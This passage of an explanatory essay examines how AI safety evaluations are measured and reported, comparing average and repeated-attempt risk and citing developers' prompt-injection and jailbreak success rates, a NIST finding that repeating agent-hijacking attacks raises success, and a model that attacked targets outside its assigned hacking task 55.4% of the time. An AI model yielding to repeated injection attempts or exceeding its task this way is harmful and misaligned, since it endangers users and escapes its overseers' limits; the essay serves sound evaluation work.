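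Reporting each category separately, as Anthropic did, solves the problem only for categories the tester thought of. It also leaves fewer prompts in each category, which makes the error in each estimate larger. If a test of 300 prompts is split evenly into 15 categories, each has 20 prompts, and a category with no harmful answers could still have an average p as high as 14%.

Averages also depend on an assumed mix of users. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests on one topic and 0.1% of all others. If the topic makes up 1% of requests, the average is 0.15%. If it makes up 10%, the average for the same model is 0.59%, about four times as high. A developer with records of real use can correct for the mix and update the correction each month, but can't know in advance what new users will ask.

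Developers rarely test on the mix of prompts that users actually send, because easy prompts would mostly yield perfect scores and waste the testing budget. OpenAI, for example, built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations that earlier models had not handled well, and warns that the error rates aren't representative of average traffic. A score averaged over hard cases can be used to compare models, but multiplying it by the number of users doesn't give a meaningful estimate of harm.

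OpenAI comes closer to measuring an expected count by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for misaligned behaviour of at least moderate severity than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside users send different tasks.

Worst-case measures also depend on assumptions. They require choosing k, the prompts and the attacks, and these choices can change the result more than any plausible change in the mix of users. A small team can still check an average, because one response per prompt estimates it without bias. The two kinds of measure fail in different ways, and a test with several responses per prompt yields both, so there is little reason to publish only one.

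### What developers publish

By late 2026, the leading developers had begun to report results for several values of k, mainly for prompt injection.

| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Use of a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
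| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also gives a rate of 57.1% in 200 attempts with safeguards switched on. The last two rows come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the table doesn't show a steady improvement from 63% to 2%. Opus 4.6's results depended heavily on the setting. In a constrained coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts, and that result alone would have made the model look nearly immune.

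The attempts in these tests are usually different attacks rather than repeats of one prompt. OpenAI describes the Gray Swan benchmark as 1,810 curated attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, and reports the estimated chance that at least one of 1, 10 or 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours. The k-try risk here mixes chance in the model's sampling with differences between attacks. Varying the attack is closer to what a real attacker would do, but a developer can't tell from the result whether one particular attack works occasionally or never.

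Two results with the same label may not measure the same thing. The comparison on Schneier on Security and OpenAI's card each use an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts. The first reports an attack success rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. The second reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The gap of seven percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol could come from different sets of attacks, safeguards or model versions. Until the cause is known, Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe.

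A high success rate per query can still leave a large risk over many queries. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of queries on which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. But if every query had the same 0.21% chance of failure, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 queries. OpenAI describes related tests, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, as saturated at 99.99%. At that rate, an attacker making 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

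In one of OpenAI's two kinds of jailbreak test, attackers talk to the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the failure rate is a k-try risk with k = n. OpenAI plots this rate against the budget. This form of reporting is preferable on statistical grounds because readers can choose the budget that matches the risk they are concerned about.

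The other test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts and reports the share that the model refused, with 95% intervals. The description of this test omits the number of responses per prompt and the temperature. OpenAI does disclose that attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expects those models to score badly and says their scores don't represent real traffic. This selection effect favours the new model, much as retesting jailbreaks that once succeeded would make a useless repair look effective. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, which guards against the different error of crediting a model that has only memorised its training attacks.

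Statements outside the system card can omit its qualifications. In a post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI writes that the model "refuses 91.5% of requests" on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That sentence doesn't specify how many responses the model gave to each request, or whether a request counts as refused if one of many responses was harmful. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 refers to "high harmless response rates" on single-turn requests, which is a fair heading for a table but is not sufficient as a claim on its own.

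Results with no observed failures need the most careful interpretation. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent draws from a wider population of scenarios, the average failure rate across that population could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. The result is compatible with a very secure model but doesn't establish that the developer has solved the problem. OpenAI is more cautious in its card, which describes a test that placed tempting targets outside the assigned task in very hard hacking puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that an observed rate of zero doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary in real use. It expanded these warnings in a revision six days after publication.

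### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should carry out rigorous evaluations and consider whether the results are valid within the test, hold outside it, and can be reproduced. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the estimate as a score, matrix, probability distribution or other suitable form. A developer could therefore comply with either an average or a worst-case estimate.

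In the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends reporting measures of uncertainty along with test results. In January 2025, NIST's staff published a blog post on agent hijacking, another name for indirect prompt injection. Repeating each attack 25 times against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The staff advised testers to repeat attacks because attackers can do so with little effort or expense, but did not make this a condition for releasing a model.

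The UK AI Security Institute distributes Inspect, an open-source program for testing language models. Inspect can repeat every prompt and combine the scores in several ways, including the mean, the most common score, the maximum and pass@k. The tester therefore chooses the estimand through a software setting. Selecting the most common score would hide rare harm, as Larsen's majority label does.

The institute also led the hacking part of the joint exercise by national testing bodies, which made ten attempts at each puzzle. The other part, led by Singapore, tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Seah and colleagues define its headline number, the pass rate, as the share of tasks on which human reviewers judged that the agent had behaved acceptably. An agent given a harmless task containing a hidden malicious instruction failed if it either obeyed the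 instruction or refused the task. One minus the pass rate therefore includes excessive caution as well as harm, and can't be read as a rate of harm.

In this exercise, Seah and colleagues do set a good example by publishing a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which an automatic judge and the human reviewers disagreed about pass or fail. The rate doesn't include the direction of the errors, so it can't show whether the judge makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

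### Rewriting a vague claim

"The model refuses 99% of harmful requests" can mean that 1% of responses are harmful, or that 99% of requests never get a harmful response. Under the first meaning, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in 20 tries at a request could range from 1% to 18%, depending on how the harmful responses are spread over the requests.

A developer could support a better claim by drawing 500 requests at random from a documented collection and sampling 20 responses to each. Suppose the judge flags 130 of the 10,000 responses, and reviewers read all 130 and confirm 100 as harmful. Two requests produced 15 harmful responses each, three produced 10 each, five produced 4 each, and twenty produced one each. The average harm probability is 1.0%, and 30 of the 500 requests (6.0%) got at least one harmful response.

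The reviewers also need to look for harm that the judge missed. They read a random 3,000 of the 9,870 unflagged responses and find no harmful ones. Any harmful response the judge missed had a 69.6% chance of being left out of this sample. If there were eleven, the chance of leaving out all of them would be less than 2%, so the developer can be 97.5% confident that the judge missed no more than ten. In the worst case, those ten belong to ten further requests, which would raise the 20-try figure to 40 requests in 500, or 8.0%. Allowing another 2.5% chance of error for the random choice of requests and responses gives an upper limit of 10.7%. The same steps give an upper limit of about 1.7% for the average, treating each request's 20 responses as one cluster.

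The claim could then read:

> A request drawn at random from the test set and sent once gets a harmful answer about 1.0% of the time (95% upper limit: 1.7%). If a user sends the same request 20 times in new conversations, the average chance of at least one harmful answer is about 6.0% (95% upper limit: 10.7%). The test set had 500 English requests without jailbreaks. The model answered each one 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, with no limit on which tokens could be drawn and the production filters off. Reviewers found harm in 100 of the 130 responses that the judge flagged and no harm in 3,000 of the unflagged responses.

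The original 99% was correct for single responses, but the second sentence gives readers concerned about repeated attempts a risk six times as high. The fourth sentence lets readers assess whether the count of harmful answers is credible. If the reviewers had read only 300 unflagged responses instead of 3,000, the judge could have missed more than a hundred harmful ones. The upper limit on the risk would then have been about 2.8% for one try and about 34% for 20.

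Beyer and colleagues would add the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything has a p of zero on every prompt and passes any test of harm, whatever k is. The claim covers only the collection it names, so it gives no limit for requests in other languages, attackers who rewrite their prompts, or the next version of the model.
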